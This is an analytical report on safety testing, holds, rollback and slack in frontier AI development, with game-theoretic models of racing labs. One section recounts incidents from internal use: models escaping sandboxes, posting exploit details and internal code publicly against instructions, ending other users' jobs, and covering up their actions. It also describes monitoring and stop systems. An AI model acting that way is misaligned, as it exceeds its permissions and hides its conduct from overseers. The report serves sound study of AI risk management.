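# Safety Testing, Rollback Capacity and Speed in the Race to Build Frontier AI

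## Testing, release and rollback, and the kinds of slack

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, test each new one for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before release, and their rivals keep working while they test. Each developer therefore has to decide how much to commit to releasing sooner and how much to hold back as slack. Slack is time, staff, compute (processing power on specialised chips) or freedom of action beyond what the current plan needs, which the developer can use to deal with surprises. People worry most about a surprise capability gain, which is an ability that appears sooner or is stronger than the developer's plans and tests allowed for.

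One side in the debate over slack argues that developers will sometimes discover danger late and need to be able to stop and fix the problem, but that competition leads them to keep too little in reserve to do so. The other side argues that a careful developer who waits loses ground to careless ones, and that holding idle compute or unreleased capability can make a sudden jump larger.

### One model from training to release

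OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through much the same stages in early 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the process in unusual detail, including what went badly.

The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then shapes its behaviour in further rounds of training. These include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on a grader's scores. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saved snapshots (copies of the model at a given moment) and kept a version without safeguards for testing. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be much stronger than its predecessors.

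Delay is simplest at this stage because an unfinished model has no customers. A hold is a decision to delay training, internal use or release until a safety condition is met. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. These holds took engineering work and delayed research, but they did not make the partly trained models worse.

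Yet a model in training can already act on the world if it has tools. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, describes a case from September 2026 in which an agent working on a training task found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes after that, and the work stopped two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since announced a central stopping system that, according to its *Control Room*, halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system shortens the time between decision and halt but not the time people need to reach the decision, and it cannot recall messages already sent.

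Evaluation overlaps with training and continues after it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In red-teaming, people or other models try to produce harmful behaviour or defeat the safeguards. Elicitation uses good prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability, so that a test does not understate it. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of an ability, such as help with biological weapons, at which their own policies require stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies.

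Some of these tests are slow and may have to start before the model is finished. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risk on several snapshots. Expert red-teaming, and trials of how much the model helps people with a difficult biological task, took longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and relied on automated scores to show that the later model had comparable abilities. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it makes the slow tests depend on the fast ones. The testing window is the time between evaluators' first access to a near-final model and the decision to deploy it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the period of internal use and testing at about six months for GPT-4 and the testing of GPT-5 at three weeks.

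A developer can always run a missing test later, but by then it may have made a decision it cannot undo. Such decisions begin at the next stage, release.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, including for research on its successors, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models are never released publicly. Anthropic had previously let its staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review. A small group ran about a dozen assessments in parallel while the model was kept out of the company's coding tools. The review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and an early version went into wide internal use on 24 February.

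The worst behaviour appeared after that, in long working sessions that a day of testing was too short to reproduce. One early version, told to escape from a test computer and notify a researcher, did both, then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked. Another published internal code on a public page against the user's wishes. A third, asked to end one evaluation job, ended similar jobs belonging to every user. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all from early versions, and acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed those versions internally.

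Access is easy to withdraw at this stage, but what the model has already done with it is often hard to undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI had told a model built for long tasks to post a benchmark result only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its restricted environment and submitted the result to the benchmark's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one from a Claude model made by OpenAI's competitor. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole working sessions, and then restored limited access.

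Research already done with a model is even harder to undo. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that decisions about internal deployment determine the capabilities that later reach the public. If staff have used a model for a month to write training code and generate training data, switching it off leaves the code and data in place, along with whatever its successor has learned from them. Delaney and colleagues add that a model or a rogue employee could corrupt the code or data, causing damage that compounds over several generations of models and is difficult to detect.

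A model's weights, the numbers set in training, can also be stolen, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Delaney and colleagues stress that stolen weights leave the developer's control entirely. A thief can train the safety measures away. This danger lasts as long as the weights are on a server, whether or not the developer has released the model. It is a state hazard, meaning danger that builds up with each month a model exists. A step hazard is danger that comes with each advance to a stronger model. A hold gives the developer time to prepare for the next step, but the state hazard of existing models remains.

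Developers can release a model in several ways, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among them. With hosted access, customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights. Gated access limits who may send those requests. On 7 April Anthropic gave a limited set of partners that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work. It withheld the model from everyone else because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic (2026) prepared a later model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. A developer can also withhold a finished model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company said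 the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

After release, the developer watches for misuse and for behaviour that its tests missed. If it finds something serious, it may attempt a rollback, which means withdrawing a deployed model or restoring an earlier version. This is technically straightforward for a hosted model. Raj (2026) notes in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI's customer-facing servers, for example, already had systems for taking deployments down. In practice, withdrawals have been messier. A rollback also prevents only future use. An attacker still knows about a software flaw that the model found, and a rival that has trained its own model on the outputs still has that model.

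Publishing the weights removes even this option. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that a developer cannot recall weights once they have been released for download, and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards. The developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies will continue to work. Other things being equal, a week of testing is therefore worth more before publishing weights than before a hosted release, because no later correction can substitute for it.

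### Four forms of slack

Time in the schedule is the most familiar form of slack. If a developer has nine weeks before launch and six weeks of tests to run, with no other work to fit in, it has three weeks of slack. The six weeks of testing don't count as slack, even if they look generous, because the plan already uses them.

Spare people and compute let a developer respond to a finding without stopping other work. Time alone may not be enough. During OpenAI's August pause, many jobs involving its Astra model stayed stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI had to prioritize safety work. The pause would presumably have been shorter if more engineers had been free.

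A lead is the number of months a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Unlike with the other forms of slack, the developer does not fully control it, because a rival's progress can use it up. When OpenAI paused, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the two companies might end up on different release timelines. A common rule is a speed limit or safety requirement that binds all competing developers at once. In principle, it would give each of them time without using up anyone's lead.

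The ability to withdraw a model is slack that a developer can use after deciding to deploy. It requires an off switch, someone with the authority to use it, and customers who can manage without the model. There should also be an earlier version ready to take over, with enough chips to run it.

Slack is different from total safety spending. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). That is a lot of compute, but the monitors use it every day, so it isn't spare. If an alert calls for a second team of investigators and everyone is busy, the developer has high safety spending and no slack. A developer with a small safety budget might have idle chips and room in its schedule.

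Slack also differs from a safety margin in a capability threshold. Suppose a developer believes that danger begins at a score of 80 on some test and sets its alarm at 60. The 20-point margin provides an earlier warning and guards against weak elicitation and growth in ability between tests. The developer still needs slack to act on the warning. If the model scores 65 on Friday and the launch is on Monday, the alarm has worked but the developer has no time to respond.

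A developer can lose its buffer without deciding to. Once it announces a launch date, any later delay becomes a public failure. If a customer contract promises the new model by a certain month, a delay is a private failure that carries penalties. A developer that has already sold its computing capacity has no chips left for extra tests or for running two versions side by side. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because demand for Astra had strained its compute. And if a developer retires the previous model and gives its chips to the new one, it has nothing to roll back to. These are ordinary commercial decisions, usually made by people who are not running the tests.

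### A late model and a fixed date

To see how the loss works, suppose a developer plans eight weeks between the end of training and an already announced launch date. Six weeks are for testing, including repairs and retesting, and two are for the safety review and loading the model onto the servers that customers use. Training then finishes three weeks late.

| Work | Planned | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
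| Automated evaluations | 1 week | 1 week |
| Elicitation | 1 week | half a week |
| Red-teaming by experts | 1 week | half a week |
| Monitored internal use | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Repair and retesting | 1 week | none |
| Safety review and decision | 1 week | 1 week |
| Loading onto customer servers | 1 week | 1 week |
| **Total** | **8 weeks** | **5 weeks** |

The delay takes up three eighths of the schedule and eliminates half of the testing. The time for loading the servers can't be shortened because the launch depends on it, and the review has to happen before anyone can make a decision. The automated evaluations stay because they are quick and produce the scores that the reviewers expect to see. Everything else is cut, even if nobody has argued that it is unimportant.

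The cuts do different kinds of damage. Less elicitation lowers test scores, which makes the model look safer. With less internal use, staff have fewer chances to see rare behaviour. If they run half a million working sessions a week, and some bad behaviour occurs independently in one session per million, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, over two weeks and 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 39%, over one. Behaviour this rare has been observed in practice. Anthropic found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Losing the repair week may matter most, because a developer that finds a serious problem in the last days of testing must now launch with a known fault, restrict the release, or miss the promised date.

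Any of the four forms of slack would have changed this. Three free weeks before the launch date would have covered the delay. Spare staff and compute would have let the developer run elicitation, red-teaming and internal use in parallel, fitting five weeks of tests into three. But there would still have been no time for the week of repairs, and employees would have been using the model before anyone had elicited its full capabilities. With a four-month lead, the developer could have postponed the launch by three weeks, accepted some embarrassment, and still been ahead. If it had kept the old model running and not published the new model's weights, it could have launched to a few customers on the promised day and withdrawn the new model if something went wrong.

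## Formal models of why racing developers keep little in reserve

A developer that promises a launch date with no time to spare has usually chosen the date with its rivals in mind. Economists and game theorists have modelled that choice. In most of their models, developers race fast even though all of them would do better in a slower race, because each keeps the benefit of its own speed and bears only part of the danger. Developers in these models choose a safety level, a speed or a division of compute rather than an amount of slack, and competition pushes them towards the choice that leaves the least room for surprises.

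### Safety as the price of winning

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The variable e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

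Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth the enmity e times the safety level. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes its AI ε more likely to end in disaster. Gain and loss balance at µ/(en), so this is the equilibrium safety level, capped at 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with µ because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

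If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the leader has safety level S and a lead of Δ, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety just below S − Δ. Winning that way is worth about S − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)S. The runner-up holds back as long as S is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets S at Δ/e. The lead is therefore the only reserve any team has. When enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, and with no lead that chance is zero.

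The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises from left to right because a team that discovers it is in a close race cuts its safety almost to nothing, while a team that discovers it is far ahead cannot go above full safety. Extra teams usually raise the risk, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and µ is large, extra teams can lower the risk, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

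Enmity is the factor that developers could change by agreement. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a pledge under which the winner gives away part of any enormous profit. Suppose the pledge covers half the profit and firms regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625 of its former value, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.48. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs.

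### Corner-cutting over many rounds

Teams in Armstrong's model choose once, whereas *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) has developers compete over many rounds, with a small income in each and a large prize at the end. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but has a probability p of losing its gains in a disaster. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers in a simulated population copy whichever behaviour earns more.

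When the final prize B, spread over the W rounds that safe development needs, is much larger than the income per round, two safe developers who share the prize each earn B/2W a round. Two unsafe developers finish s times faster and keep the prize with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p)sB/2W a round on average. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when p exceeds 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour needs a much higher p to spread by imitation. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. Adding each type's two payoffs gives relative totals of 3s(1 − p) for unsafe developers and 1 for safe ones, so safe behaviour spreads only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

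With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would earn more if all were safe, but they still drift into being unsafe. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain one that cuts corners and wins. Making the disaster hit safe competitors as well changes neither threshold, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one already had almost nothing to lose.

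Han and colleagues find that below 33%, enforcing safety lowers social welfare, and they warn regulators against it. But they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else, so the warning applies only where developers bear most of the damage themselves.

The result also depends on the prize being near. When the prize is remote, income per round matters more and caution spreads easily. With the costs and incomes that Han and colleagues use, and no chance of an unsafe developer being caught, a strategy of being safe as long as the rival is safe takes hold once the probability of disaster exceeds 25%. Up to a probability of 50%, though, developers would earn more on average if they were all unsafe.

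Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, test a different assumption, that every developer competes equally with every other. They place between 100 and 1,024 developers on networks. The results change little on a regular grid, but unsafe behaviour becomes much rarer on networks where a few developers have very many connections and most have few. The second result is encouraging for the wider AI industry, but a handful of frontier developers who all compete with one another look more like the original, fully connected case.

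### The price of one more month

Unlike the two models above, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race in months. Three labs start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among customers, research into stronger models, and safety research, whose share Gan fixes at 5%. The model includes both state hazard and step hazard, which fall as safety knowledge grows.

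A lab that puts less compute into capability research arrives later, but with more safety knowledge. Let H be cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, so that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. A V of 5% a month means one more month lowers H by 0.05.

Under a common rule all the labs slow down together. They receive the full safety benefit V and pay only r, the monthly discount rate, because each gets its payoff a month later. Nobody gains or loses ground. They accept the month if

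V ≥ r.

Now suppose that one of N level labs considers slowing down alone. Its own model accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay brings a safety benefit of only V/N. It still pays r. It also loses ground in the contest for commercial leadership, where a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. From a level position, each month of delay costs it a fraction κ(N−1)π/N of its expected payoff, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives

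V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is 0.75% and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A racing lab waits only if a month's delay cuts cumulative hazard by about 8.3%, the sum of the two terms. Under a common rule, the required cut is 0.25%, a thirty-third as much.

If a month's delay would cut the risk by 5%, the three labs together would gladly accept it. But each lab counts only a third of that reduction, 1.67%, as its own benefit. It weighs this against 0.25% for discounting and 2.5% for its lower chance of winning the prize, a total of 2.75%, and so keeps going.

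The outcomes differ widely:

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Gan treats the 75% as the upper end of a range. If the input is 25% instead, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%, and a racing lab demands a hazard cut of 1.7% a month. The labs still race, though the gap narrows from 69 percentage points to 21.

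The share of the gap that comes from the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first, because the two causes multiply each other. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. A lab that ignores two thirds of its own hazard treats every gain from speed as three times as large.

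### Extra safety work and lone restraint

A regulator might require more safety work without regulating speed. Gan models this by raising every lab's safety share from 5% of compute to 25%. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all the remaining compute, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1%.

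The offset follows from the racing condition. When safety knowledge improves, a month of delay removes less hazard, so V falls at any given speed. The labs then speed up until V is back at 8.3% or they run out of compute. In a related calculation, making safety research 1.5 times as productive would cut the risk from 75% to 51% if labs kept their research share at 50%. Instead, they raise that share to 78% and the risk falls only to 59%, so the added speed cancels about a third of the reduction.

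Required safety work is still useful, since a fall of 21 points is large. The model probably also overstates the full offset. At 75% research and 25% safety, the labs have stopped serving customers, which has no penalty in the model but would ruin most companies.

Restraint by one lab reduces risk by less than its share of the industry might suggest. If one of the three cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The restrained lab arrives about four years after its rivals and has almost no chance of the prize, so the other two have slightly less to win from each other. By the same arithmetic as before, the cut in hazard they require to accept a month of delay drops from 8.3% to about 7.5%. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a slightly larger share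 of the corresponding common reduction. If one lab cuts research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do, so the single lab achieves 30% of the full reduction.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord puts no limit on speed, so it leaves the racing condition unchanged and the labs race as before. The audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort, though the offset limits how much. Adding a voluntary pledge on speed would not help, because at the common rule's pace another month of delay cuts hazard by only 0.25%, and any lab could gain by breaking the pledge. Gan's analysis covers only incentives and does not model how well auditors detect dangerous behaviour, which is most of their job under the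 Accord.

### The number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar view of competition with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and the AI it builds is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though building the AI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

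In their model, giving each firm more staff and compute always speeds up arrival, but the effect on the danger at arrival reverses at the critical number of competitors. Extra resources can leave room for safety as well as speed when there are few competitors, but make the outcome more dangerous in a crowded field. Whether spare compute reduces the danger therefore depends on how competition leads its owner to use it.

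In Gan's model, each additional lab brings its own compute. With two labs, a lab will wait a month only if doing so cuts the hazard by at least 5.0%. That threshold rises to 8.3% with three labs and 10.6% with four, while the share of compute that goes to research rises from 11% to 50% and then to 95%, the model's maximum. These results assume that total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, an extra competitor can make the others slow down, but total risk still rises with each added lab in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

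The two models disagree more sharply about restraint by a single firm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too and all may end up better off. Gan finds that rivals barely react when one firm holds back slightly, because the chosen numbers fall exactly on the boundary between two cases. Rivals would slow down if the prize were larger relative to what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it were smaller. A firm that wants to lead by example cannot rely on either result without knowing how much of the value goes to the winner.

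### What rivals can see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds almost the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams were safest when they knew least. Its model has two firms that earn profits throughout the race and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold advances steadily on its own. While the stronger firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than the threshold.

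The outcome depends on the size of the hazard. In one example, a firm's profit grows at rate 2 with its own capability and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint, or pacing, is not. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen. At 0.9, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its current profit, and racing forever is worth 0.345. A firm that slows down while its rival races gets only 0.340, so each firm would pace if it expected the other to and would race otherwise.

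Pacing survives in this middle range because a firm that breaks away soon faces a racing rival. Secrecy weakens this threat. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new capability stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release, so a cheating firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and keep it afterwards. In the same example, if the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above the threshold, their formula allows pacing only if capabilities stay hidden for no more than about 0.6 units of the model's time. These units do not translate into months, but longer secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator such as METR inside the companies to shorten the delay.

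The conflict with Armstrong's result comes from whether developers choose once or repeatedly. If they make one irreversible choice, learning that the race is close can only push them to gamble, but if they choose repeatedly, they can see when rivals show restraint and respond by doing the same. The repeated case seems closer to reality because developers constantly revise their plans, though a final decision to publish a model's weights resembles the single choice.

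More transparency does not always help, even with repeated observation. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

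Gan considers a stronger form of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace set by the common rule. The condition is strict, because a delay in publishing restores part of a lab's head start and private research restores more. Foreign rivals can also read the findings.

### Which assumptions carry the results

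Gan's figures depend on κ, the value of a head start, which nobody measured. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put 50% of their compute into research, the share the scenario assumes. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race at that speed, but it is not evidence that they do. With κ half as large, the labs use 8% of their compute for research, take 29 months and run a 49% risk. With κ twice as large, they use 95%, take under 15 months and run an 81% risk.

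For some inputs, such as a full-speed catastrophe probability below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The survey figures do not assume such a rapid takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's input, but many people in the field may still hold beliefs in that range. At 10%, a month of delay at the assumed speed would remove only 0.63% of cumulative hazard, less than the 0.75% a lab would demand even with no prize to win. Someone who believes the risk is that low therefore does not need rivalry to explain why labs hurry.

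The fit also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. When the same danger is concentrated in fewer months, lingering at each capability level adds more risk and delay protects less. With κ unchanged and a nine-month period, the labs go to the 95% ceiling.

Fixing safety effort at 5% also matters. Gan's labs gain nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose, they would move all the compute used for serving them into safety. Real labs need to keep their customers, and the model cannot be used to predict how they would divide their compute.

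Including revenue in Gan's model could make labs faster or slower, because a lab that slows down has more compute to sell but an older model to sell it with. Leaving revenue out almost certainly makes the common rule too slow, since companies that lived on their sales would hardly agree to put only 0.06% of their compute into better models for nearly six years. The omission does not seem to cause the race, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn money throughout and still race when the hazard is low. But those firms can also respond to each other, while Gan's choose one research share and keep it. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge would collapse therefore depends partly on leaving out retaliation, which might hold the pledge together.

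Slack depends most on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been, whether or not capabilities advance during that year. If researchers learned nothing while they waited, a month of delay would only add a month of exposure to existing models. V would then be negative at every speed, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

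## Formal models of how much delay is worth

Even with no rivals, a developer would have to weigh what its safety researchers learn during a month of delay against the extra month in which its existing models remain a danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares these two effects for a single developer, using the same 18-month scenario as the racing model.

### The hazard equation

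Gan measures capability with an index F, which rises from 0 at the start of the scenario to 1 at its end. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard λ, the monthly rate at which it strikes if it has not struck already, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the monthly state hazard at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress, dF/dt, converts it to a monthly rate. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both hazards, and knowledge gained now also lowers the hazards from every later model.

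A developer that spends twice as long at every level and learns nothing doubles its total state hazard. Its total step hazard stays the same, because it passes through the same levels. Slowing down at every level therefore lowers risk only if S grows enough in the extra time.

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan derives a rate from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which is also the source of the 75% risk at full speed. In the same worked example, the risk falls to around 40% if outside assessors hold down each company's risk. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the period, which requires each month of ordinary safety research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Most of the results below depend on that rate, which comes from a forecasting group's judgement and Gan's interpretation of it.

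### What one month buys

Suppose a developer pauses for a month and then continues along the path it would otherwise have taken. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the safety knowledge gained during the month, and w the hazard of the current model while progress stands still. The new knowledge removes about mA of the hazard ahead, and the wait adds w. The month lowers risk if

mA > w.

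At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so the month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. That lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 72%.

Later pauses reduce risk less, because less hazard lies ahead and the current model is more dangerous. After month 15.9, a pause raises the risk. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a developer that waits for clear signs of trouble may pause too late to reduce the risk. But Gan assumes the developer keeps running its newest model while it pauses. If it could go back to an older, safer one, w would be smaller and pauses would still reduce risk for some time after month 15.9.

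The condition also shows how far below Gan's 8.3% the effect of safety research could fall before delay stopped being worthwhile. At the start, if the full-speed risk is still 75%, safety research needs to remove only 0.17% of later hazard a month, a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. By month 15, halfway up the capability scale, it has to remove about 5%, so the case for late delay is much more sensitive to error in the estimate.

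If safety research produces nothing, slowing down usually increases the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's examples, a rule that cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7% lengthens development from 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A one-year pause at the very start is an exception. It lowers the risk by 4.7 points if the developer then returns to its usual research share, because its compute grows during the pause and it passes more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels. Gan assumes that each step is equally dangerous at any speed, and without that assumption the reduction in risk could disappear.

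### Learning first and developing later

A regulator might want to promise both that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to meet the ceiling.

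Putting all compute into safety research, instead of the usual 5%, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because in Gan's model half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns to compute. At that rate, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months (before rounding). The developer has 30 months: 18 for development at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone would take more than 30 months, and the developer could not keep both promises under any policy.

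Even at the assumed productivity, 17.2 months of pure safety research followed by 18 months of development would overrun the limit by five months. In Gan's solution, learn-then-replay, the developer spends the first 12 months using all its compute for safety and does not advance capability. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so the developer then has four times as much, and 12.5% of it can do the work that 50% would have done a year earlier. The developer uses that 12.5% to follow the original path exactly one year late, and the other 87.5% to keep producing safety knowledge during development.

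This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes, and at 69% it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. If safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed, Gan's proofs do not show whether another policy would keep both promises.

Customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan counts this as a loss of only 13% of services over five years, because customers in the later years have far more compute and better models. The plan assumes that compute keeps doubling, although a company with no sales for 30 months would struggle to pay for the chips. A regulator that could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose a milder version, with 7.5 months of learning and 39% of compute for customers after that. This version reduces five-year services by 4.1% and leaves about the same 8% risk.

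Growth in compute means a developer loses little by starting late, but it also makes the plan more tempting to abandon. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a developer with four times the compute could go twice as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, guessed at a similar relationship in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, saying that ten times the compute would make research about three times as fast.

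Staying at the ceiling, a hazard of 0.0492 per month, for all 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

### Customers or capability research

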